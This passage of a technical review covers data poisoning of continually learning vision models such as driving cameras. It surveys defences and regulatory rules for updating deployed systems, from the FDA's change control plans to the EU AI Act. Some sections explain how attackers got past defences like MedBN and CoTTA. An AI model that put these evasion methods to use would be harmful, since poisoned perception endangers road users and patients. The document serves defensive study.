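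MedBN uses the median only for the centre. It calculates the spread as the root mean square distance from the median, as in the third row of the normalisation table, so the attacker's values can still shrink the other inputs' values. Park and colleagues also tried the median absolute deviation, which gave strong protection but reduced accuracy substantially, so they left it out.

Later attackers got past MedBN by designing their images on a copy of the network with ordinary normalisation, then sending them to a network with MedBN. Rifat and colleagues found that the defence then did little against the Feature Collapse Attack, and the trigger attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Nguyen and Nguyen explain that a small change to most values doesn't move the median, so gradients do little to guide an attacker's search. MedBN hindered that search more than it protected the network, so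 a test that attacks MedBN directly can overstate the protection.

Blending the batch statistics with the stored ones, as Schneider and colleagues did for small batches, also defends against the attack, because an attacker can't change the stored ones. If the stored mean and variance in the example are 0 and 1 and get 60% of the weight, the blended mean moves only to 0.4, and a value of 1 from an unpoisoned input becomes 0.28. Wu and colleagues found that a 60% weight reduced DIA's success on ImageNet-C without lowering accuracy on corrupted images, while higher weights did lower it. Using only stored statistics in the last few layers, where DIA distorts the signals most, gave further protection but lowered accuracy by about two points.

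Even an 80% weight on older statistics reduced Tent's error under the Feature Collapse Attack only from 38.0% to 33.6%, compared with 19.7% without an attack. The weight also limits adaptation to real changes, since a network that relies mostly on clear-day statistics can't adjust fully to fog.

Starting from an adversarially trained model also helps. With eight malicious images in a batch, this reduced DIA's success on ImageNet-C by about 80%, and adapting the statistics still improved accuracy on corrupted images. But with 32 malicious images, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time.

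### Confidence filters

The filters in EATA and SAR can stop poison that works by making the model uncertain, but an attacker can instead produce images that the model classifies confidently. Park and colleagues found that DIA's images already tended to have low entropy. These images made up 20% of a batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. The images in the Feature Collapse Attack and the trigger attack also tended to have low entropy, and EATA and SAR gave no clear protection against either. SAR's search for flat regions has a similar weakness, because many malicious images produce small gradients like those of ordinary images.

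A filter that selects which images the network learns from can't protect the batch statistics if the network has already calculated them. Rejecting an image at that stage keeps it from updating the weights, but it still affects the predictions for the other images in the batch.

Filtering needn't harm honest adaptation, as EATA's results without an attack show, but a stricter filter might reject many honest images in heavy fog.

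### Augmentation, averaged weights and random restoration

To find out which parts of CoTTA protect it, Su and colleagues added similar measures to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C. They used a filter that accepted only predictions whose entropy was below 5% of the maximum.

| Defences | Error, confident poison | Error, uncertain poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Confidence filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
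| Filter and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Filter, augmentation and averaged weights | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Random restoration alone | 29.7% | 50.7% |

Augmentation brought the largest improvement against poisoned images that the model classifies with high confidence. The attack depends on precise pixel changes, which augmentation can disrupt by altering the image again. Averaging then limits how far any one update moves the model. Random restoration helped on its own but added nothing when combined with the other defences, and it erases what the model learned from clean images at the same rate as what it learned from poisoned ones.

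An attacker can prepare for these defences too. CoTTA reduced the success rate of the wave-pattern trigger attack on CIFAR-10-C to 13.6%. Nguyen and Nguyen then blurred, cropped and flipped the attacker's images to make their effect more consistent, and the success rate rose to 41.4%, even though they had not optimised the attack against averaged weights.

In Su and colleagues' tests without an attack, CoTTA made slightly fewer errors than Tent, so its defences didn't reduce accuracy there. The defences do take more computation, and the averaged teacher responds slowly when conditions change. Since averaged teachers can eventually collapse even on clean streams, an attack that has little effect in a short test might succeed if it continues for longer.

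### Keeping users apart

A provider can prevent attacks through shared statistics by never mixing users in one batch, or by using a network that calculates its statistics within each image. To prevent attacks on the weights, it must keep a separate adapted model for each user or reset the model after every image, as in MEMO. Less frequent resets limit how long the damage lasts. Rifat and colleagues note that such resets would defeat TePA, which depends on poison accumulating over consecutive batches, but a reset between batches can't stop an attack that causes harm within a single batch.

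A driving camera with its own model has no other users, but its batches may still include scenes that a stranger has arranged. The attacker would have to put the poison in front of the lens, where distance, angle and light would change it. The main experiments altered digital benchmark images directly and usually assumed control of at least 5% of a batch, so they provide little evidence of how easily someone at the roadside could poison the model.

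## From 2022: detecting poisoned updates, and the limits of defence

Suppose the maker of the driving camera receives its first delivery of labelled night images. Training on them will change the network a lot, because night looks very different from day, but training on poisoned images can also change it a lot. If the maker rejects every large change, the camera never learns about night, and if it accepts every change, a supplier can poison the camera. Kloft and Laskov avoided this problem in their calculations for the moving mean by assuming that the average of the honest data never changes.

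### Real drift and adversarial drift

Programs that learn from data streams often include a drift detector, which signals when the data have changed enough to require a new model. Some detectors track the model's error rate, and others compare recent examples with older ones. A small difference triggers a warning, and the program starts training a replacement model on the newest examples. If the difference grows, the replacement takes over.

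Korycki and Krawczyk point out that these detectors measure how large a change is without examining what the new examples contain (*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, 2020 preprint of work published in 2022). An attacker can therefore set off a false alarm during a stable period, and the replacement model then trains on the attacker's examples. During a real change, poisoned examples can contradict the honest ones and slow adaptation. If people label only the examples that look new, an attacker can also waste their time with examples made to look new.

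Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two types of attack. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts separate corrupted examples, such as images with wrong labels. These examples don't cause a false alarm but can distort the response to a real change. Noise filters may catch some of them. In concept-based poisoning, the examples form a coherent group that resembles a genuine new condition. Outlier filters miss such a group, but the attacker needs to know a lot about the real data to create it.

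Their own detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network that learns to reconstruct each example together with its label. The reconstruction error for an example with features $x_i$ and label values $y_k$ is

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2+\sum_k (y_k-\tilde{y}_k)^2}$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{y}_k$ are the reconstructed values. The detector averages this error over each batch and fits a straight line to the averages to find their trend. Three batches with errors of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.21 have a slope of only 0.005 per batch, while 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 have a slope of 0.10. A brief disturbance therefore has less effect than a lasting change. The detector itself learns from the stream, so Korycki and Krawczyk also changed its training to reduce the influence of corrupted examples.

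The design assumes that real drift becomes more and more common in the stream, while attacks are intermittent and make up a small share of the data. Some attacks don't fit these assumptions. The "Boiling Frog" attack on the traffic monitor added more poison each week, and a contractor who supplies a whole delivery of night images controls all the new data.

### Measuring how much a task changes the network

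Pawlak and colleagues, who showed that blurring the images of one task harmed performance on earlier and later tasks, also propose a defence against poisoned deliveries. The manufacturer saves the network before training it on a new task, then checks how much the training changed it. If the change looks suspicious, the manufacturer restores the saved network and skips the task.

The check runs the new task's images through the old and new networks and measures how far each layer's average activations have moved. It then keeps a running total of these distances from the first layer to the last. Plotted layer by layer, the total tends to rise more steeply for poisoned tasks than for clean ones. If three layers move by 1, 1 and 1, the running totals are 1, 2 and 3, and the line from the first total to the last rises at 45 degrees. If they move by 1, 2 and 3, the totals are 1, 3 and 6, and the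 angle is 68 degrees. The check treats a task as poisoned if the angle is above a set threshold.

To set the threshold, Pawlak and colleagues trained on one early task several times with different random seeds and recorded the angles. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for four ways of choosing a threshold from those angles. The "bait" attack blurs only half the classes.

| Threshold | Clean tasks rejected | Whole-task blur detected | Bait detected |
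|---|---|---|---|
| Highest angle | 2% | 80% | 60% |
| 90th percentile | 2% | 85% | 70% |
| Highest angle minus the interquartile range | 9% | 95% | 70% |
| 75th percentile | 20% | 95% | 80% |

Catching four out of five bait attacks would mean discarding one in five honest deliveries. A threshold at the 90th percentile gave the best overall accuracy, but its usefulness depends on how common attacks are. If one delivery in 100 contained bait, this threshold would produce about three false alarms for every attack it caught.

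These rates are also uncertain. Pawlak and colleagues describe the test set as 92% clean, but their overall accuracy figures fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, which would make the 2% a single false alarm. The clean tasks were all groups of ten classes from the same collection of photographs, and none represented a legitimate change as large as that from day to night, which might also produce a steep line.

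The method also relies on the first task being clean. Pawlak and colleagues found that poisoning that task did the most lasting damage, though they note that a manufacturer usually has more control over its first dataset than over later ones.

### Removing suspicious images and recovering some of them

Rejecting a whole delivery is wasteful if only 5% of its images carry a backdoor trigger. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (September 2026), Lin, Ye and colleagues try to remove only the poisoned images. Their system uses a frozen pretrained backbone and adds a small network, called an expert, for each task. It freezes each expert after training, so any backdoor the expert had learned would stay.

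Training on a new task has four steps:

1. For each class, divide the images into two clusters according to the backbone's features. Set aside the tighter cluster as suspicious, because images with the same trigger tend to resemble one another.
2. Train the new expert on the remaining images.
3. Give each suspicious image a new label, using the prediction of the most confident expert. Accept the image if it passes a consistency check against the average for that class.
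4. Train the expert again on the remaining and recovered images.

The first step has some exceptions to protect clean data. For example, if the smaller cluster contains more than 35% of a class, the system normally keeps the whole class, since the two clusters may be two natural varieties.

The consistency check compares gradients. If $h$ is the list of features that the classifier receives and $p_y$ is the probability it gives to class $y$, the gradient for that class's weights is

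$$\nabla_{W_y}L=(p_y-1)\,h$$

The check measures only the angle between the image's gradient and the gradient for the class average. The factor $p_y-1$ is negative for both, so it doesn't affect the angle. Apart from rounding errors, the check therefore compares features, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

The table shows results on CIFAR-100, learned in ten tasks with 5% of the images poisoned. One attack used a small white square as its trigger, and the other was a version of Guo and colleagues' latent attack.

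| Method | White square: accuracy | White square: attack success | Latent attack: accuracy | Latent attack: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 33.0% | 40.7% | 61.8% | 42.1% |
| GEM | 75.3% | 2.5% | 73.5% | 14.5% |
| Purification and recovery | 90.9% | 0.1% | 92.2% | 0.1% |

With the new method, attack success never exceeded 1.2% across three datasets and three attacks. The differences in accuracy are less informative, because the new method trained for six passes over each task and the others for one, and each figure comes from a single run. Even without an attack, DER++ scored 39.8% with the same backbone, compared with the 88.5% that Janson and colleagues' class-average method had reached with a pretrained backbone.

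The filter's effect is clearer in a comparison averaged over three runs. With experts but no filter, accuracy was 89.9% and the white-square attack succeeded 27.5% of the time. Adding the clustering step raised accuracy to 91.4% and cut the attack's success rate to 0.1%. Adding recovery as well made little difference (91.2% and 0.1%). In a separate test, recovery raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%, but that version chose experts by their confidence instead of by the distance to stored class averages. It is therefore unclear how much recovery contributes to the complete system.

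Lin and colleagues report how the filter affects the finished model, but not what share of poisoned images it catches or what share of clean images it discards. They warn that an attacker could shape the poisoned images' features to avoid detection, but they did not test this. The filter also needs clean images in each class for comparison, so it would probably miss the bait attack, which blurs every image in the affected classes.

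### Hu and Duan's three dimensions

These experiments show that particular defences stopped particular attacks. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, presented at the ICML conference, ask which attacks a defender can provably withstand. They study learners that find the weights after task $t$ by minimising the error on the new data plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights:

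$$L_t(w)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H_t\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=w-w_{t-1}$$

Here $L_t(w)$ is the average error on the task's examples, $\Delta$ is the change from the previous weights, and the matrix $H_t$ sets the strength of the penalty on change in each direction. The weights that minimise the sum become $w_t$. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has this form. The attacker knows the current model and data and tries to raise the error over all tasks, while the defender chooses $H_t$ to keep that error low.

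The theory classifies attacks along three dimensions:

- **Frequency:** An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks $K$ grows in proportion to the total number $T$. It is infrequent if $K$ stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues.
- **Size:** The attacker has a budget $M$ for the expected squared size of the changes to each poisoned task. An attack is unbounded if $M$ grows at least in proportion to $T$, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
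- **Pattern:** A shifted attack changes the average of the data. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages zero.

A defence succeeds if the model's error converges to that of the best possible model as the number of tasks grows.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted, of any size | No general guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent, unbounded and non-shifted | No general guarantee of convergence |
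| Infrequent, of any size and pattern | Convergence with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent, bounded and non-shifted | Convergence, which a better choice of penalty can speed up |

### The impossibility theorem

According to the theorem behind the first two rows, there are problem instances in which no method using this update rule can guarantee convergence against such attacks, even if every task's honest data come from the same distribution.

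Hu and Duan prove it with a learner that estimates a single number. Each task supplies one measurement $y_t$, equal to the true value plus random noise, and the attacker adds $\eta_t$. The update becomes

$$w_t=c_t\,w_{t-1}+(1-c_t)(y_t+\eta_t)$$

where $c_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the strength of the penalty. Suppose the true value is 10 and the attacker adds 2 to every measurement. If the penalties are weak enough for the learner to forget its starting value eventually, its average estimate approaches 12. If they are so strong that it never fully forgets the starting value, an error there can remain forever, even without an attack. No choice of penalties avoids both problems.

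The measurements look exactly as they would if the true value were 12 and nobody had interfered, so more data of the same kind can't settle whether anyone did.

In the second type of attack, the attacker adds noise with mean zero and variance $M$. Averaging $T$ measurements divides the variance by at most $T$. If the variance is 100 for 100 tasks and 1,000 for 1,000 tasks, the average has a variance of at least 1 in both cases, so a longer run doesn't help.

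The theorem does not cover learners that follow a different update rule, such as systems that keep trusted examples or combine separately trained models. A model that fails to converge can also still be useful. If the attacker added 2 to only one measurement in ten and the learner weighted all measurements equally, its average estimate would approach 10.2, a small but permanent error.

### Task-to-task verification

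When attacks are rare, the defender can try to find the poisoned tasks and undo them. The defender can't identify them by the size of an update alone, because a large update may come from a poisoned task that pushes an accurate model away from the truth or from an honest task that corrects a model poisoned earlier.

Task-to-task verification therefore compares two successive updates:

$$d_t=\left\lVert D^1_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})-D^2_t\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\right\rVert$$

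Hu and Duan choose the matrices $D^1_t$ and $D^2_t$ so that the influence of the older weights $w_{t-2}$ cancels out. For the learner that estimates one number with a constant $c$, subtracting $c$ times the previous update from the latest one gives

$$(w_t-w_{t-1})-c\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})=(1-c)(y_t-y_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ now include any poison. The score depends only on the difference between the last two tasks, whatever happened before them. The table shows four cases with $c=0.5$, so that each update moves the estimate halfway to the new measurement.

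| Situation | Estimate before | Last two measurements | Updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tasks correct a poisoned model | 14 | 10, 10 | −2, −1 | 0 |
| One poisoned task | 10 | 10, 14 | 0, +2 | 2 |
| The true value changes | 10 | 10, 14 | 0, +2 | 2 |
| Two tasks with the same poison | 10 | 14, 14 | +2, +1 | 0 |

If the score is unusually high, the defender discards both updates and restores the weights that preceded them, because either task could be the poisoned one. The last row shows one reason the method isn't suited to frequent attacks. The third row shows that an honest change can look exactly like an attack. The theory assumes that one correct model fits every task, which rules out that case.

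Under this and other assumptions, Hu and Duan prove that the final expected squared error in the weights is at most of order

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability of any false alarm during the whole run. The formula combines three effects. To avoid false alarms over more tasks, the defender has to raise the threshold, so the squared error that an undetected attack can introduce grows in proportion to $T$. Each task has roughly $1/T$ of the influence on the final weights, which divides the squared error by $T^2$. Finally, $K$ attacks that push in the same direction multiply it by $K^2$.

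With ten poisoned tasks, $K^2/T$ is 1 after 100 tasks and 0.01 after 10,000. If the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to $T$, the bound also grows, so it provides no guarantee.

The proof covers linear regression in which the attacker changes only the labels. The tasks must also keep supplying information about every direction in the weights. Hu and Duan calculate a bound on the size of undetected attacks for the next task that would reveal the most about them. If the actual next task reveals less, a larger attack might go undetected.

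Comparing updates exactly requires full matrices, so for a large network the defender would keep only the diagonals, as EWC does.

### Limiting the damage from frequent noise

If the attacker can poison every task, rejecting suspicious tasks could leave nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan therefore choose the penalty so that bounded noise with an average of zero does as little damage as possible.

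Noise does more damage in some directions than in others. In their linear model, the sensitivity of direction $j$ is

$$s_j=\frac{\gamma_j}{n\,(\lambda_j+\gamma_j)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma_j$ measures how much information the task contains about that direction, and $\lambda_j$ is the penalty on changing it. The attacker gets the most damage by putting the whole budget into the most sensitive direction.

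Suppose there is one example and two directions, with $\gamma$ values of 4 and 0.25. With a penalty of 0.5 on both, the sensitivities are 0.20 and 0.44, so the attacker would choose the second direction. Raising its penalty to 0.87 reduces its sensitivity to 0.20. The attacker then gains nothing by choosing one direction over the other, but the model learns more slowly in the second.

Hu and Duan's defence balances these effects after every task, assuming the worst possible attack on that task. It doesn't require knowledge of which tasks are poisoned, but it requires an upper limit on the attacker's budget and an estimate of the ordinary noise. With the standard EWC-style penalty, the error caused by the attack already shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The new penalty makes that error smaller but doesn't change the rate. The proof covers a special case where the set of vulnerable directions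 stays the same.

### Ten poisoned tasks in a hundred

Hu and Duan tested verification on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split at random into 100 tasks of 500 images. They poisoned ten of the tasks. On CIFAR-100, the system trained a linear classifier on features from a frozen backbone, and the attacker added 10 to every feature. On CIFAR-10, it trained a small convolutional network from scratch. Verification raised an alarm when the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores.

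Verification detected all the attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, though even without the defence, accuracy on clean images gave little sign of the poisoning. Hu and Duan do not give a false-alarm rate. In the theoretical algorithm, an alarm discards the last two updates, but in these experiments it only restored the model from before the current task.

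Detection was probably easier here than it would be on the road. Because the tasks were random samples of the same images, the data had no natural shifts that could be mistaken for an attack. Adding 10 to all 768 features is also a much cruder attack than the altered images that Li and Ditzler used. However, the experiments went beyond the proof, which covers changes to labels but not to features.

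An iCaRL-style replay method without EWC's penalty did better than EWC against the ten attacks. It stored five images per class on CIFAR-100 and ten on CIFAR-10, and mixed them with the training data for each new task. Most of the stored images were clean, so they counteracted the poisoned data in a new task.

In another test on CIFAR-100, the attacker could poison every task with noise designed to do the most damage. Replay then did much worse than EWC and the new defence. Hu and Duan attribute this to replay's lack of a penalty, which made the model respond more strongly to noise in its most sensitive features. Replay may also have lost its clean reference, because the attacker could poison the tasks that its stored images came from. The new defence learned faster than EWC and lost less accuracy.

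A combination of replay and a penalty might resist both kinds of attack, but these experiments did not include one.

### Guarantees based on when data arrived

The guarantees in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) assume a limit on how long an attack lasts, not on how much data it contains. An attacker who can upload 100 poisoned images can often upload 100,000, but can't upload them on a date that has already passed. The guarantees allow attackers to choose when to submit each example, but assume they can't forge the date when it became available.

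They measure an attack by its earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is the time between its first and last poisoned examples. Within limits on both, the attacker may insert or remove any number of examples.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate classifier for each period, such as a month, on data from the latest $n$ periods. The most recent $k$ classifiers then vote on each new input. Poison from one month can only affect classifiers trained on that month's data.

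Suppose 24 classifiers are each trained on a different month of data, and 20 vote "pedestrian" while four vote "pole". A seven-month attack could change at most seven votes, so "pedestrian" would still win by at least 13 to 11. An eight-month attack could produce a tie. If each classifier were trained on three months of data, a seven-month attack could affect nine of them, and the guarantee would cover attacks of only up to five months.

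Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which a model had to sort into 41 categories. Using 24 classifiers, each trained on one month of headlines, they could guarantee a sizeable share of the predictions against attacks that had begun up to 8–11 months earlier, or that had lasted up to 6–9 months. A guaranteed prediction is one that the attack could not have changed, though it may still be wrong.

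Using more classifiers strengthened the guarantees but slightly reduced accuracy, because the older classifiers had learned from outdated news. The effect of old data varied by category. Training on the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month reduced accuracy on world news from 59.0% to 25.6%, but raised it on travel from 52.3% to 62.3%.

For a driving camera, the vote could delay learning about a new condition. If the first night images arrived this month, 23 of the 24 classifiers would have been trained without them. An attacker could also defeat the guarantee by poisoning a little data every month. Voting can require little compute if the classifiers share a frozen backbone, as they did in this test, but a backdoor in the backbone would affect all of them.

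### What each defence has to trust

| Defence | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Robust drift detector | Most of the recent stream, with labels for at least part of it |
| Measuring the change in each layer | One early task, similar in size to later ones |
| Purification and recovery | The pretrained backbone, and enough clean images in every class |
| Task-to-task verification | Most tasks, including the recent ones that set the normal score |
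| Penalty against frequent noise | No particular data, but the assumed limits on the noise must hold |
| Voting over time | The dates, any shared backbone, and most of the periods in the vote |

None of these defences requires trusted images of the new condition, and without such images the manufacturer can't easily tell an honest night delivery from a poisoned one. The manufacturer could have its own staff collect and label a few hundred night images, then test the network on them before and after training. Poor results would reveal a blurred delivery, but the test wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless the images happened to contain its trigger. Someone would also have to label images for every new condition, and as Korycki and Krawczyk warn, an attacker can use up that labour by faking new conditions.

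## 2019 to now: how deployed systems are allowed to change

Manufacturers can avoid many of the risks of learning on the device by keeping the released model fixed. Instead, they collect data from devices in use, retrain the model in a data centre, and test the new version against the old one. They then release it in stages and keep the old version in case something goes wrong. Most rules for medical devices and vehicles assume an arrangement like this, though some allow for devices that update themselves.

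### Tesla's retraining loop

In a conference talk in June 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company collected training video from its cars. Tesla wanted the cars to estimate the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone, without radar. Its engineers wrote 221 triggers, or conditions that make a car save a short video for upload. One trigger was a disagreement between the camera and the radar. Software in the data centre then labelled the clips. Because it could use later frames as well as earlier ones, it could estimate a vehicle's speed better than a network limited to earlier frames.

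Tesla retrained the network on these clips and sent it to customers' cars in shadow mode, where it made predictions that didn't affect the driving. Tesla then used the network's mistakes to guide the next round of collection. After seven rounds, the training set had a million ten-second clips.

Shadow mode exposes a network to real roads at no risk to the driver, but it can't show what happens when the car acts on the predictions. Testing that requires some drivers to use the new version first. In October 2021 Tesla released version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software to owners in an early-access programme, and some of them soon reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla went back to the previous version and then sent out a corrected one. In its recall report, which covered 11,704 cars, Tesla attributed the problem to a communication fault between two chips, which made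 the video networks run less consistently. Retraining had not caused the fault, and a test of the network alone would have missed it.

Releasing a new version to a small number of cars first limits the harm from a fault, but the fault takes longer to find. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 hours of driving and 1,000 cars get the new version. If each drives for an hour a day, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 63% after ten days and 95% after 30. In a million cars, it would appear about 100 times on the first day. A staged release gives little protection against a backdoor, because the attacker can wait for the full release before using the trigger.

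Rolling a model back to an earlier version restores the old weights but doesn't change the training data. If poisoned images caused the problem, the model will learn from them again at the next retraining unless engineers trace and remove them first.

### What a release test has to contain

A single accuracy score would miss most of the failures described in earlier sections, so a release test needs several parts, each with its own pass mark.

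| Part of the test | Evidence that overall accuracy can miss the problem |
|---|---|
| Every old condition, scored separately | A gain on new conditions can hide a loss on old ones |
| Natural corruptions, such as fog and noise | HRNet scored 80.4% on clear streets and 20.6% at night |
| Adversarial inputs | On shuffled digits, GEM kept 96% clean accuracy while accuracy under attack fell from 78% to 12% |
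| Rare, dangerous cases | On CLAD's night images, a network could score well by recognising cars and missing pedestrians |
| Images that the training stream can't influence | If a supplier's images are all blurred, test images from the same delivery will be too |

Rare cases require the most data. If a model fails on a share $p$ of a certain kind of scene, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, this chance has to be at most 5%, which gives

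$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that a camera misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 at night would therefore take about 30,000 different night scenes with pedestrians, and the model would have to detect the pedestrians in every one. Simulated scenes can add to the total, but they are weaker evidence, as with artificial fog.

The last row of the table matters most for security. The manufacturer's own staff can collect these images on routes they choose and keep them from the engineers who train the model.

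### Slower learning and a narrower route for poison

Offline retraining is slow. A car that meets an unfamiliar kind of fog has to drive with the old model until the manufacturer has collected and labelled new images, then retrained and tested the model. Present evidence suggests that the car loses little accuracy by waiting instead of adapting as it drives. On the Swiss bad-weather scenes, training on labelled images helped far more than the best method for adapting on the road. The case for adapting on the device is stronger where the manufacturer can't collect the data, as when hospital images must stay in the hospital.

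Strangers can still influence what the cars upload, and triggers may increase that influence. Suppose a fleet records a million ordinary frames and 100 frames that an attacker has staged to look unusual. If the triggers select one ordinary frame in 1,000 but every staged one, the attacker's frames make up 0.01% of the recordings but about 9% of the uploads.

The attacker has less control after the upload. Human annotators would label most staged scenes correctly, which blocks attacks that depend on wrong labels. Engineers also have time to look for clusters of similar uploads. They can mix the new images with old ones, which confined the damage in Pawlak and colleagues' blurring experiment. Poisoned images can still get through if their labels are correct or if they fool automatic labelling software.

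### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale. A manufacturer normally has to apply again after a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for manufacturers that often retrain their models. In a discussion paper of April 2019, the FDA suggested approving some changes in advance. The manufacturer would include a "predetermined change control plan" in the original application, and would not need to apply again for changes that followed the plan.

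Congress made this law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US statute on medical devices. The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. It issued the guidance again on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for the same three parts as the earlier version. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes them in detail:

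- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often they will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether they will be the same on every device.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. If a change fails for a reason that the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out.
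- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The protocol should keep test data separate from training data, and compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. If each update were compared only with its predecessor and allowed to lose one point of accuracy, a model that started at 90% could fall to 70% after 20 updates while passing every test. The guidance also includes questions about what prevents people from maliciously adding or deleting data, and whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

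One of its hypothetical examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The manufacturer's plan allows the software to run on more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification and performance stays equivalent. Moving to a heat-sensing camera would need a new regulatory application because the plan doesn't cover that type of camera. A version for patients instead of doctors would also need one because it would bring risks that the plan doesn't address.

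The guidance allows a plan to cover changes that software makes by itself, continuously, and differently for each hospital or patient. The FDA says it "will consider" such plans, notes their added complexity, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. In late 2024, however, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported.

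The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, stresses that plans are optional. But section 515C is law, and it exempts only changes that are consistent with an authorised plan, so a manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably have to apply again. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the August version of the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

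### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act, mainly to simplify it and delay parts of it. The amendment appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which keeps the provisions on continued learning.

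Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. A camera that trains on its own pseudo-labels seems to be a clear case of such a loop. Systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial inputs.

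Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider had already specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will keep complying as it changes. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act gives much less detail about what to test.

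Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Recital 155, which explains the duty's purpose but isn't binding, mentions the risks of systems that continue to learn (AI Act Explorer). The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance, due by 2 September 2027.

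The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which, read literally, includes every frame a camera uses to update itself. Article 10 requires training data to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, but nobody can check those frames before the camera learns from them.

The amendment moved the start dates for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

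| Perception system | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Face recognition that identifies people at a distance | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices that the Act classes as high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Driving cameras | Not directly; EU vehicle law applies |

Systems on sale before these dates must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act doesn't specify whether a model's own learning could count as a design change.

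For cars, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain new vehicle rules. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists this among the provisions already in force. The duty refers only to the part of the Act that contains Articles 8 to 15, so it covers feedback loops and poisoning but not the exemption for changes fixed in advance or the duty to monitor after sale.

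### UN rules for vehicle software

UN Regulation No. 156, on vehicle software updates, has been in force since January 2021. It is binding in the countries that apply it, including EU members, and has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. The United States does not apply it.

The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management system and must renew the certificate every three years. Before each update, it must assess and record whether the change affects anything that the authorities checked when they approved the vehicle type. If so, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. For updates sent over the air, it must also protect them from tampering and tell the user about them. If such an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

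This duty to restore the old software concerns faulty installation, so an update that installed correctly and then recognised fewer pedestrians would not trigger it. The regulation also defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, which fits offline retraining well. A camera that changes its own weights on the road receives no package, and the manufacturer has no moment at which to assess the change. It is hard to see how such a camera could meet the regulation's purpose unless the approval covered everything the camera might learn.

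### Evidence that tests cannot yet supply

A manufacturer that retrains a model offline can test each version before release. If the model updates itself hundreds of times an hour, the manufacturer would have to show in advance that every possible version will comply. The AI Act's requirement of continuing compliance and the FDA's request to assess the combined effect of all changes both suggest that regulators would expect this kind of evidence.

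Short tests don't show that a model will stay accurate as it keeps updating, since methods such as ETA did well on them and collapsed on longer streams. If a manufacturer restored the source model after every 1,000 updates, it would only have to study what can happen between resets. But that would still include any sequence of images that a vehicle might encounter on the road or an attacker might supply.

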